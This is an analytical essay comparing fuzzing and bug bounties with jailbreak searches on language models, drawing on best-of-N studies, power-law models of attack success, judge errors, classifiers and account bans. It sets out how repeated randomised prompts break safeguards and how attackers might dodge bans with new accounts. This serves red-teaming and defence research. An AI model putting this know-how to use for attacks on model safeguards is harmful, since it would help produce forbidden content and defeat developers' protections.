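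The last human contribution is the check that detects a failure, which Manès and colleagues call the bug oracle. Miller and his co-authors looked only for crashes and hangs, but some serious bugs cause neither. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including private keys, while the server kept running normally. Modern fuzzers catch such bugs with sanitizers. Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing* that these tools insert extra checks into the program. The choice of check also affects which bugs a search finds. Of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied, 52 per cent were of types that mainly crash a program or exhaust its resources, which are easy failures for a machine to detect.

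### When random testing beats systematic testing

Analysing a program before each test takes time that a random tester could use to make more attempts. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out when the analysis is worth it. They divide a program's possible inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. A random tester picks inputs blindly, and each test takes one unit of time. A systematic tester never tests the same group twice, but each test takes c units.

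With 100 groups of equal size and a c of 2, the random tester is ahead at first. After 80 units of time, it has visited 55 groups on average, and the systematic tester has visited 40. The random tester then slows down because it keeps landing in groups it has already visited. Both have visited 80 groups at 160 units, and the systematic tester finishes at 200, when the random tester still has about 13 groups left to visit.

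For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit on what a systematic test can cost. To cover a share x of all inputs sooner than random testing does, where x is at least 63 per cent, each systematic test must cost less than

1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

times as much as a random one, where e is about 2.718. For 90 per cent coverage, the limit is about 4.1 times. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41, and in their experiments it had to be faster still.

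The comparison favours systematic testing because it assumes no repeats, which no real method achieves. But in the simulations, a systematic tester could be considerably slower and still keep up with a random one when a few groups were huge and a great many were tiny, because the random tester then spends most of its time in the huge groups. The logarithmic curve suggests this uneven case.

Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once that should find more per unit of time. It did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. If the groups are equal in size and a systematic test takes c times as long as a random one, the switch should come when the share of groups still unvisited falls below 1/c. That share is the chance that a random test reaches a new group, while the systematic tester reaches a new one every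 c units of time. If a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one, the tester should switch after covering half the groups. If it takes 20 times as long, random testing should continue until it has covered 95 per cent of them. A tester with a slow expert and a fast program would therefore run the program first, and for a long time, provided the expert can avoid repeating what the program has covered.

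### Fuzzing code that keeps changing

These models assume that the program stays the same, but OSS-Fuzz tests software that developers keep changing. Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million of its sessions across 878 projects. Fuzzers found a bug in the first session for 36 per cent of projects and in the second for 20 per cent. The share fell below 5 per cent by the 26th session and then stayed around 2.19 per cent, even after thousands of sessions.

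That long, flat tail doesn't fit a logarithmic curve. If the program never changed, a logarithmic curve that gave 20 per cent in the second session would give about 1 per cent in the 26th and about 0.03 per cent in the 1,000th. The most likely explanation is that developers keep adding bugs. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77 per cent of the bugs that fuzzing found. In their own data, coverage fell in 28 per cent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 18 per cent of those that didn't. They think large additions of new code probably caused the falls.

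If most new bugs come from recent changes, it should help to fuzz more after a risky change. In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the days on which developers had introduced a vulnerability, using 15 projects and 15,210 days of changes. Only 2.28 per cent of all days were risky, compared with about 6 per cent of the days the model flagged, so most of its warnings were false alarms. They then simulated several rules for how many extra fuzzing sessions to run after each flagged day, where one session is a project's normal daily amount of fuzzing.

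| Rule for extra sessions | Extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found, of 968 | Sessions per vulnerability | Sessions per additional vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the number of lines changed | 11,084 | 121 | 92 | 92 |
| Median number that past vulnerabilities took | 35,925 | 209 | 172 | 282 |
| Random number from the middle half of past cases | 188,985 | 278 | 680 | 2,218 |

The estimate from lines changed almost halves the number of sessions per vulnerability, from 172 to 92. All three rules use the same predictions about which days are risky, so the reduction comes from deciding how long to search. Part of it comes from stopping earlier, since the rule that uses the fewest sessions finds 88 fewer vulnerabilities than the median rule. The last column, which is not in the study, divides the extra sessions each rule uses by the extra vulnerabilities it finds compared with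 the rule above. Those values rise steeply, as expected from a logarithmic curve. The figures for sessions per vulnerability are only rough, because the simulation counts a vulnerability as found if the extra sessions at least equal the number of days OSS-Fuzz took to find it.

### How far the analogy with language models goes

Searching for jailbreaks resembles fuzzing in that failures are rare and a machine can make attempts without supervision. In both, frequent failures also make rare ones harder to find. OSS-Fuzz marked 11 per cent of the bugs it checked for this problem as "fuzz blockers", which turn up so often that the fuzzer can't properly test the code beyond them. Similarly, a jailbreak search that keeps succeeding through the same weakness may find little else until the developer fixes that weakness or the search stops rewarding repeats. New versions of a model, like new code,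 can introduce new flaws, so a developer can't rely on the results of an old search indefinitely.

Automated attempts on a language model are cheap compared with an expert's time, but not compared with fuzzing. Böhme and Falk chose OSS-Fuzz programs that could run more than 1,000 inputs per second, or over 21 million in six hours. At the previous section's invented price of 10 cents per automated attempt, that many attempts on a language model would cost more than $2 million. A budget of $1,000 would buy 10,000 attempts, and going from there to 21 million takes more than three tenfold increases. On a logarithmic curve where each tenfold increase finds five more flaws, the smaller search would miss about 17 flaws that the larger one would find.

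Language models also give no signal as clear as a crash when an attack succeeds. A fuzzer can discard millions of uneventful runs because a crash is usually unmistakable. In a jailbreak search, a person or program has to judge what each reply means, and the judging errors can outnumber the real successes when those are rare. Böhme and Paul leave the problem of recognising failures out of their analysis because it affects random and systematic software testing alike. In jailbreaking, it would affect automated search more than expert search, since a program that makes a million attempts needs far more judging than an expert who makes a hundred.

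Random outputs also make Böhme and Paul's groups hard to apply to language models, because the groups require that an input either always reveals an error or never does. Software sometimes breaks this rule too. Ding and Le Goues classed 13 per cent of the OSS-Fuzz bugs as flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably reproduce them. Developers had left 86 per cent of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12 per cent of the others. OSS-Fuzz usually ignores flaky bugs unless they appear very often. With a language model, the same policy would throw out a jailbreak that works once in a hundred tries, although an attacker could try it a hundred times. A developer could make each result repeatable by recording the model's random draws and treating them as part of the input. But ordinary users can't choose those draws, so the developer would still need to know how often each prompt works.

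The biggest difference between fuzzing software and searching for jailbreaks is that a jailbreak attempt has to preserve the meaning of a request. Random characters broke a quarter of the Unix programs because a program has to do something with any input it receives, but random characters contain no forbidden request for a language model to answer. If a damaged image file crashes a viewer, the viewer has a bug whatever the picture shows, whereas a model may answer an altered request only because the alteration made it harmless. A jailbreak search therefore needs a way to vary the wording while preserving the request, which is much harder to specify than a file format. People or other language models have to do this rewording, so more of the skill goes into generating the attempts.

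Code coverage can't guide a jailbreak search either, because a language model runs practically the same code for every prompt, and the lines that ran would show almost nothing about how close an attack came. Without a substitute, such as a score for how far a reply went towards complying, a search has to pass every barrier in a single attempt, like the fuzzer that needed a million tries instead of 2,000. Böhme and Falk found that 32 grey-box fuzzers that did not share their useful inputs did little better than 32 black-box ones, so parallel jailbreak searches may also gain a lot from sharing partial successes.

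Fuzzing results don't show whether jailbreak discovery also follows a logarithmic curve. It would if a model's flaws were spread over many levels of rarity, as software bugs seem to be. But safety training and classifiers might remove most of the common flaws and leave a cluster of similarly rare ones. A search would then find almost nothing for a long time, followed by many flaws in quick succession, and a developer who extrapolated from the quiet period would stop searching too early.

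## Repeated attempts on a language model

The closest thing to fuzzing a language model is to send it one forbidden request repeatedly, with small random changes that leave the request readable, until it complies. This takes almost no skill once somebody has written the program, so it shows what effort and luck can achieve with little skill.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried this method on the leading models of the time. They took 159 forbidden requests, allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked every apparent success by hand. They succeeded on 89 per cent of the requests with GPT-4o, 78 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once, without changes, had worked for 0.6 per cent of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none with Gemini. With 100 attempts per request, the success rate was already 41 per cent with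 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 per cent with GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

Success depended partly on luck, both in the random changes to the prompt and in the model's random choice of words. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20 per cent of the time. Changing the prompt still helped. On the strongest model from each of three companies, 500 attempts with varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 attempts with an unchanged prompt.

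In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 450 requests, with 25 random variations of each. They made each model always pick its most likely next word, so only the variations could change the reply. The success rate rose by as much as 11 to 21 percentage points on three families of models with safety training. Larger models tended to be safer.

Those models are now two years old, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) put 7,826 forbidden requests to two Anthropic models, disguising each request in six fixed ways. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17 per cent) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04 per cent). If every success came from a different request, the disguises worked for at most about 1 per cent of the requests on Opus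 4.8 and 0.2 per cent on Fable 5. But Franco tried each disguise only once per request, so these figures don't show how often thousands of random variations would succeed.

Repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success in some settings. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card of February 2026 on prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

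### Why average success climbs so slowly

These success rates rise with more attempts, but much more slowly than they would under the formula for a single flaw. If every request had the same chance of success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, breaking 41 per cent of them in 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5 per cent per attempt. The program should then have broken 99.5 per cent of the requests within 1,000 attempts, but it had broken only 78 per cent after 10,000.

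*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The average of this chance over many requests with different values of p can fall far more slowly, as a power law. It is then proportional to k^(−b) for some fixed exponent b, so making ten times as many attempts divides the average by 10^b.

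The simplest example is a set of requests whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average failure after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1).

This result can also be derived without calculus. Each attempt is equivalent to drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and it succeeds if the number is below p. All k attempts fail only if p is the smallest of k + 1 random numbers (p and the k draws). Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that every attempt fails is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts therefore leave 10 per cent of the requests unbroken, and 99 leave 1 per cent.

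The table compares this set with one in which every request has a p of 0.5 and another in which most requests are either very easy or very hard. All three sets have an average success rate of 50 per cent on the first attempt.

| Attempts per request | Still unbroken, every p = 0.5 | Still unbroken, p spread evenly | Still unbroken, p bunched near 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
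| 9 | 0.2% | 10% | 18.5% |
| 99 | practically none | 1% | 5.7% |
| 999 | practically none | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The last column uses a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for average failure under any Beta distribution. The last column and the evenly spread set are both special cases of this formula.

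The decline slows because the easy requests drop out early. In the evenly spread set, after k failed attempts at a request, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(k + 2). This probability falls from one in two at the start to one in 101 after 99 failures, although no request has become harder. This affects how to read Franco's finding that successful attacks mostly succeed early. In one kind of automated search with at most three rounds, the first round produced 247 of 477 apparent successes against Fable 5. Franco concludes that more rounds bring diminishing returns, which is true for the average request. But in the evenly spread set, the first attempt produces two-thirds of the successes from three attempts, even though the third attempt at any given request is as likely to succeed as the first.

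### What sets the exponent

As with software bugs, the requests that have not succeeded after k attempts are mostly those whose p is below about 1/k, so average failure depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that average failure falls as k^(−b) if the density of requests at small p is proportional to p^(b − 1), because the share of requests with a p below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−b). They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

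An even spread has a flat density, so b is 1. In the bunched set, b is ½, and the density rises without limit as p approaches zero. A smaller b means that more requests are nearly impossible and the decline is slower. Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small exponent as rapid growth in risk, but their formula gives slow growth. As b approaches zero, the requests spread evenly across levels of rarity, which gives the logarithmic curve seen in fuzzing.

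Hughes and colleagues' results suggest a small exponent. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts cut the share of unbroken requests from 59 to 22 per cent, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.2. An even spread would have cut the share about a hundredfold. At the observed rate, halving the remaining 22 per cent would take about 25 times as many attempts, or 250,000 per request.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on the same data and on language models solving 128 mathematics problems. For most of the models, the estimated chances of success were bunched near zero, as the theory requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the average success rate rose faster than a power law. The program had broken every request on that model within its budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise. They also show that the failure rate on each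 request falls exponentially, but this is weaker evidence because their method counts the successes on each request and ignores their order, which gives a nearly exponential curve even if the chance of success changed along the way.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law. In experiments on five small open models, with up to 10,000 variations per request, the exponent grew slowly as attempts increased. Biroli gets a better fit by assuming that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, which gives fewer requests a p extremely close to zero than a power law does. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to an exponential decline after enough attempts, but Biroli thinks this may only reflect the limited number of requests in a test set. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the number of attempts far exceeds 1/p for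 that request, the average has to fall exponentially. On either account, the slow climb comes from differences between requests.

### The hard core

A smooth average curve doesn't show which requests are still unbroken, or how many attempts each would take. In Biroli's fit for the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a typical request has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being broken on each attempt, so it takes about 80 attempts on average. A request two standard deviations harder has about a 0.04 per cent chance and takes about 2,750. Some requests may be impossible to break. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to this case, in which average success levels off below 100 per cent by the share of requests that can't be broken.

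In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report results from 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on an open model. One classifier stopped 95.6 per cent of the attempts. If every attempt had had the same 4.4 per cent chance of success, about 99 of the requests would have succeeded at least once, but only 10 did. Another safeguard stopped 99.8 per cent of the attempts, yet 12 requests succeeded at least once because the successful attempts were spread more thinly across requests. A developer who compared only the rates per attempt would think the second safeguard was over 20 times as good.

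Skill helps most on the hardest requests. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, an expert who triples that chance saves about 13 attempts on average, which hardly justifies the expert's fee. If the chance is 0.001 per cent, tripling it saves about 67,000 attempts. If it is zero, only an attacker with greater reach can succeed. Hughes and colleagues measured one such gain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random variation alone took 6,000 attempts per request to break 74 per cent of the requests, but only 274 when combined with an established jailbreaking technique. Adding the technique to the program required no extra skill, although somebody had to invent it first.

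An attack with a higher average chance of success per attempt can still do worse on the hardest requests. Feng and colleagues compared random variation with a trained attack model on GPT-4.1-mini. The trained model did better on the first attempt, but random variation had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, according to one of their two judges, random variation had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests and the trained model on 75 per cent. The trained model apparently had almost no chance on more of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues also saw a ranking reverse on a small open model when they changed the budgets. One attack led another by 64 to 32 per cent, then trailed it by 16 to 66. They had changed the number of separate searches as well as the number of replies, so the reversal can't be attributed to repetition alone.

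### Attempts that are not independent

All of these formulas assume that, for a given request, attempts are independent. Two replies to the same wording are not, because the wording affects both replies' chance of success. Biroli therefore treats chance differences between wordings separately from chance differences between replies to the same wording.

Suppose that one variation in 20 works 20 per cent of the time and the rest never work, so the average chance of success is 1 per cent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success if each attempt uses a different variation, 37 per cent if they try ten variations ten times each, and only 5 per cent if they try one variation 100 times. Counting attempts therefore overstates effort when many of them are near copies.

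A hundred attempts can amount to one if the prompt stays the same and the model's replies barely vary. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment. One of their methods always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they had set the target model to reply with almost no randomness, so they described its 100 replies per request as "one attempt replicated". They reran the whole experiment with more randomness and now recommend checking how many of the replies are different.

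Correlation between attempts is also a problem for attackers facing some real safeguards. A classifier that always gives the same result for the same input will block every copy of a prompt if it blocks the first. Attackers then have to vary the prompt in a way that changes the result, and whether random changes are enough depends on the classifier.

### How repetition produces false successes

A lenient judge can make repeated attempts look more effective than they are. If a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of failed replies, a model that never complies will still appear to have complied with 63 per cent of requests after 100 attempts at each. False successes are most likely on the hardest requests, because a program that stops at its first success makes the most attempts at them, and each attempt is another chance for the judge to err. As a result, even the requests that the model never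 complied with can all be recorded as successes.

This helps explain why the keyword check reported far more successes than reading by hand did in Nguyen and colleagues' test of plain repetition. Some replies that the automatic methods counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

Researchers have dealt with false alarms from automatic judges in different ways. Vega and colleagues counted a request as broken only if the share of its 25 replies that the judge marked as successful was above a threshold, which they set using 1,220 human ratings. This reduces false alarms but can also discard a real success that happened only once. Hughes and colleagues avoided that by checking successes by hand. However, their program stopped trying a request once the judge reported a success, so if a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken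 even though it had not had its full 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why success on two of their models seemed to level off. Franco required at least four of five AI judges to agree. In one campaign against Claude Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the successes that the search program had reported.

### Limits and bans

Researchers usually make their attempts without anyone trying to stop them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how many requests a user sends, or close the accounts of users who keep asking for forbidden things. Franco's tests did not include this kind of monitoring, which he expects to make real attacks less successful.

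Bans would do more damage to persistent attackers than to skilled ones. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each failed attempt, and closes the account when it does. An attacker whose chance of success is p per attempt then succeeds before the ban with probability

p / (p + 0.01 × (1 − p)).

An expert with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned. This falls to 50 per cent for someone with a 1 per cent chance per attempt, and to 9 per cent for someone with a 0.1 per cent chance. Without bans, all three would eventually succeed.

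An attacker can open new accounts, and ten of them would raise the weakest attacker's chance of success from 9 to 61 per cent if the company failed to link them. The attacker would then have to set up and pay for each account as well as pay for each attempt. None of this protects a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can run a private copy and try as often as the hardware allows.

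## Bug bounties: the number, variety and pay of searchers

Someone who repeats one method finds the flaws that method readily exposes, then finds new ones more slowly. Bug bounties can address this by inviting many people who search in different ways. Supporters of bounties argue that this variety matters more than individual brilliance or total hours, because everyone has blind spots that more hours don't remove. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where bounties have been used for much longer than for AI models.

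### Why a second searcher can beat a longer search

Brady, Anderson and Ball proposed the theory behind this argument in *Murphy's Law, the Fitness of Evolving Species, and the Limits of Software Reliability* (1999). *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, by Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), summarizes it. The theory compares bugs in a program to genes in a species, and a tester's choice of inputs to an environment. Testing removes only the bugs that those inputs expose. A tester with different skills and a different mindset provides a new environment, which exposes bugs that the first tester might never have noticed.

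In the formula for many flaws, each searcher has their own chances, p_i, so a flaw that is hard for one person to find may be easy for another. Suppose each searcher makes 1,000 attempts on the earlier example program, which has 25 flaws in five groups of five. The chance of finding a given flaw per attempt runs from 1 in 100 for the easiest group to 1 in 1,000,000 for the hardest. If all the searchers are alike, the same flaws are hard for everyone, and an extra person only adds another 1,000 attempts. At the opposite extreme, the 25 chances are shuffled among the flaws separately for each searcher.

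| Searchers | Flaws found if all are alike | Flaws found if lists are shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 24.7 |

In the example, two different searchers find 14.4 flaws with 2,000 attempts between them, while one searcher alone would need about 13,000 attempts to find as many. All the searchers are equally skilled, since each would find 8.7 flaws alone. Real searchers fall somewhere between the two columns, because they learn from the same sources and some flaws are easy for anyone to find.

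### Thirty-five bounty schemes on HackerOne

Maillart and colleagues tested the theory on 35 public schemes run through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for other organisations. They collected the date and amount of each reward the schemes had paid up to February 2016. Another 45 public schemes on the platform did not publish these details.

The number of bugs found in a scheme grew as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs. Some researchers found far more than others. The share who found more than x bugs in one scheme fell as x^(−1.63), so for every 100 researchers who found more than five, about 32 found more than ten. Most schemes had a burst of discoveries in the first weeks, after which the weekly number fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch.

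Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person can find only a limited number of bugs in one scheme, so a company should keep recruiting new people instead of trying to hold on to its best performers. They describe researchers as complements, meaning each adds something the others can't. They therefore criticise Uber for using its bounty partly to pick out people to hire, which they think could discourage everyone who doesn't expect a job.

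The figure of 1.10 is weaker support for this than it looks, because it comes from comparing different schemes, not from adding people to the same one. A large company with a lot of software attracts more researchers and has more bugs, so the two numbers would rise together even if extra people contributed little. To separate the two effects, a platform would have to invite different numbers of people, chosen at random, to search similar targets.

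The count of researchers is also unreliable, because the data are records of rewards and probably leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Suppose two schemes each attract 1,000 equally skilled people who work equally long, but the second company's software has ten times as many bugs. The average searcher finds 0.1 bugs in the first scheme and one in the second, for totals of 100 and 1,000. If the finds are spread at random among the searchers and there are no duplicate reports, about 95 people earn a reward in the first scheme and 632 in the second. An analyst who saw only the rewards would calculate an exponent of about 1.2, even though both schemes had the same number of searchers.

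The evidence that individuals run out of bugs is doubtful too. With a tail exponent of 1.63, someone who has found more than one bug has a 32 per cent chance of having found more than two, while someone who has found more than ten has an 86 per cent chance of having found more than eleven. The most prolific people are therefore the most likely to find another bug. This would make sense if a few people are much more skilled or work many more hours than the rest, because most of those who find more than ten bugs will belong to that group.

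A limit would show up as a cut-off, a point beyond which high totals are rarer than the power law predicts. Maillart and colleagues report a cut-off, but give it as about 40 bugs per person in their text and about 400 in a graph caption. Even with no limit, only about 1 in 400 of the people who found more than one bug would have found more than 40, and about 1 in 17,000 would have found more than 400, so a modest data set would contain hardly anyone above either figure.

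Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how long anyone spent searching. Someone with 30 finds may have worked 30 times as long as someone with one. The results are compatible with both the variety theory and a crowd of similar people who put in very different amounts of effort.

### What the decay exponents compare

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compare the slowdown in bounties with the slowdown in fuzzing. They write the rate of discovery after time t as

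R = C × t^(−α),

where C is the initial rate and α determines how quickly it falls. For the HackerOne crowd, α is about 0.4, so the rate falls by 24 per cent each time the search doubles in length. For simple black-box fuzzers, earlier experiments gave an α of between 2 and 4, depending on the software. The rate then falls by 75 to 94 per cent with each doubling.

An α of 1 gives the logarithmic curve that Böhme and Falk found with more advanced fuzzers. If α is above 1, the total number of finds levels off. With an α of 2, for example, the second week yields half of all the bugs that the search will ever find after the first week. If α is below 1, the total keeps growing until the search ends or the software runs out of bugs. Lohn and Jackson interpret a small α as a sign of a creative tester, who still finds new bugs after the easy ones are gone.

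That interpretation assumes a constant rate of attempts, which is reasonable for a fuzzer running on one machine but not for a crowd that can lose interest. If the number of active hunters fell as t^(−0.4) and each remaining hunter found as many bugs as before, the bounty curve would look the same even if the bugs had not become harder to find. Maillart and colleagues found signs that hunters move to new schemes. In the simplest version of their analysis, each new scheme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing scheme. Twitter's rate of discovery hardly fell, and the rate at the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch, perhaps because of publicity or changes to the schemes.

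New hunters also keep joining, while the fuzzer stays the same. This may well be why the crowd's rate of finding bugs falls less than the fuzzer's, which would support the variety theory. A fairer comparison would add a different kind of fuzzer every few weeks.

Changes in the software could have the same effect. The OSS-Fuzz data has a long, flat tail, probably because developers added bugs. That tail corresponds to an α near zero, lower than the bounty crowd's, and it took no creativity. The gap between 0.4 and 2 to 4 therefore describes how finds slow down over time, but doesn't measure how much more inventive people are than machines.

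Lohn and Jackson also ask whether it is better to have a faster searcher or a more creative one. They imagine one AI system with the crowd's α that works ten times as fast, and another that works at the crowd's speed but has an α of 0.04. By their formula, the creative system would take about 600 weeks, or eleven and a half years, to find as many bugs per week as the fast one. They conclude that speed is more useful to a developer that wants to clear out bugs before a release. The same is probably true for a developer that replaces its AI models every few months, unless only the creative system can reach the most dangerous flaws.

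### How often two people find the same flaw

If searchers differ, they should rarely find the same flaws. In the 25-flaw example, two identical searchers with 1,000 attempts each would share 81 per cent of their finds, compared with 35 per cent for two searchers with shuffled lists. Researchers have measured such rediscovery in real software, mainly because governments want to know whether others will find the vulnerabilities they keep secret.

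Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins to find that just under 8 per cent of the vulnerabilities had more than one independent finder. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated from more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including ones in Chrome, Firefox and Android, that a second party finds 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities within a year. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 vulnerabilities that a private group had kept secret, along with working attacks for them. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile in a year.

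These rates differ partly because the studies could not all detect the same kinds of rediscovery. A Microsoft bulletin credits a second finder only if that person reports the flaw before the fix comes out. Browser developers keep a list of incoming reports and can mark duplicates, so their records show more of the second finds. RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody made the flaw public, so it would miss a find by a rival group that also wanted to keep the flaw secret.

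The flaws also differed. People who collect vulnerabilities for secret use have reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to notice, while a browser's list of reports includes many easy finds. Browsers also attract many more searchers than obscure software does. If outsiders have a 5.7 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a year, the formula for repeated attempts implies that three times as much searching would raise the chance to about 16 per cent, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues estimated.

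A low rediscovery rate doesn't prove that searchers differ, however. If a program has 1,000 equally hard-to-find flaws and each searcher finds 50 at random, any two searchers will share only about 5 per cent of their finds, even if they search in the same way. To tell whether the low overlap comes from differences between searchers or just from the large number of flaws, a researcher would need to have people repeat their searches and check whether their new finds overlap more with their own earlier finds than with other people's.

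### Who pays for a search that finds nothing

A company pays an employed security tester for every hour, including the ones that turn up nothing, but it pays bounties only for results. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) compared the two costs in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*. Over roughly three years, Google paid about $580,000 in rewards for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for flaws in Firefox. Each bounty program cost about as much as employing one security engineer, yet it found around a quarter of the vulnerabilities that the company fixed in its browser.

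The comparison overstates how efficiently bounty hunters search. The rewards don't include the wages of the staff who read the reports, and they cover only part of the hunters' work. If hunters spend nine hours in ten on searches that earn nothing, the company gets ten hours of searching for every hour it pays for. That is a good deal for the company, but it doesn't mean that the hunters needed less effort per bug than an engineer would have.

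For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters in 2019 what influenced their choices, then asked 159 others, most of them recruited from people who had written public bug reports, to rate the answers. They also interviewed 24 people. More than half of the larger group spent under ten hours a week on bounties. Of the 115 who gave their annual bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned at least $75,000. The survey could not include people who had tried bounties and given up, so the typical beginner probably does worse.

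One interviewee described going for weeks without finding a bug and called it depressing. Four said they kept a full-time job for financial stability. Seven thought payment should reflect effort as well as the outcome, which would shift some of the risk back to the company. Hunters rated slow replies from companies as the biggest problem and ranked duplicate reports among the top five.

A duplicate report usually earns nothing, because only the first person to report a bug gets the reward. This rule gives people a reason to search where others don't. Suppose ten hunters are certain to find an easy bug with a $1,000 reward. Each has a one in ten chance of being first, so the bug is worth $100 to each on average. If only one hunter has the background to find a harder bug with the same reward, that bug is worth $200 to them on average, even with a 20 per cent chance of success.

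The survey has some evidence of this sorting. Most interviewees preferred targets built with technology they already knew, and three said they could reduce duplicates by avoiding the easiest bugs. But hunters also learn by reading each other's published reports. One said that when a new report comes out, everyone tries its method on other companies, which makes the crowd less varied for a while and produces duplicates. Twelve interviewees preferred new schemes, mostly because they expected more bugs to remain, while six preferred older ones, whose staff have more practice at handling reports.

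Data from HackerOne suggest why people move between schemes. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the chance of reaching a given number of finds by the total reward for that many finds. Within a single scheme, the total reward for ten finds was about 25 times the reward for one, but the chance of reaching ten was about 70 times smaller, so the product fell by nearly two-thirds. When they counted finds across all schemes, the product rose by about half. These calculations leave out the time hunters spend and combine people of unequal skill, so they don't show when any particular hunter should leave a scheme.

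A company can try to offset the slowdown by raising its rewards over time. Ozment proposed an auction in which the reward for the next bug starts low and climbs until somebody claims it. A hunter who knows of a bug can hold out for more money, but risks getting nothing if another hunter reports it first. The company could use the reward at which a bug is claimed as a rough measure of how hard its bugs have become to find. The starting reward and rate of increase are difficult to set, though, because the company doesn't know how much work it takes to find a bug or how many people are looking.

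### AI tools and the price of skill

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to get into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees, and from there into OpenAI's internal code. They exploited ordinary software flaws, not a jailbreak. By their own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), this took less than 72 hours from the first discovery. OpenAI fixed the flaw in its own systems about 14 hours after their report and later paid them $6,500. It said the payment covered only that flaw, and that the community forum through which they had entered was outside its bounty.

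Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that the team spent less than $3,000 on AI use, which left at least $3,500 for the work of three people. If all three worked for all three days, they each earned about $390 a day, not counting the months they had already spent researching AI companies.

The researchers' knowledge and the model both contributed to the result. They suspected that the forum's sign-in system could lead to more valuable accounts. They knew from past work that the forum software was a hard target, so they had the model examine one of the components the software relied on. In *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, Collins (2026) reports that the same team struggled to exploit the flaw with Claude Opus 4.8 and succeeded after Anthropic released Opus 5.

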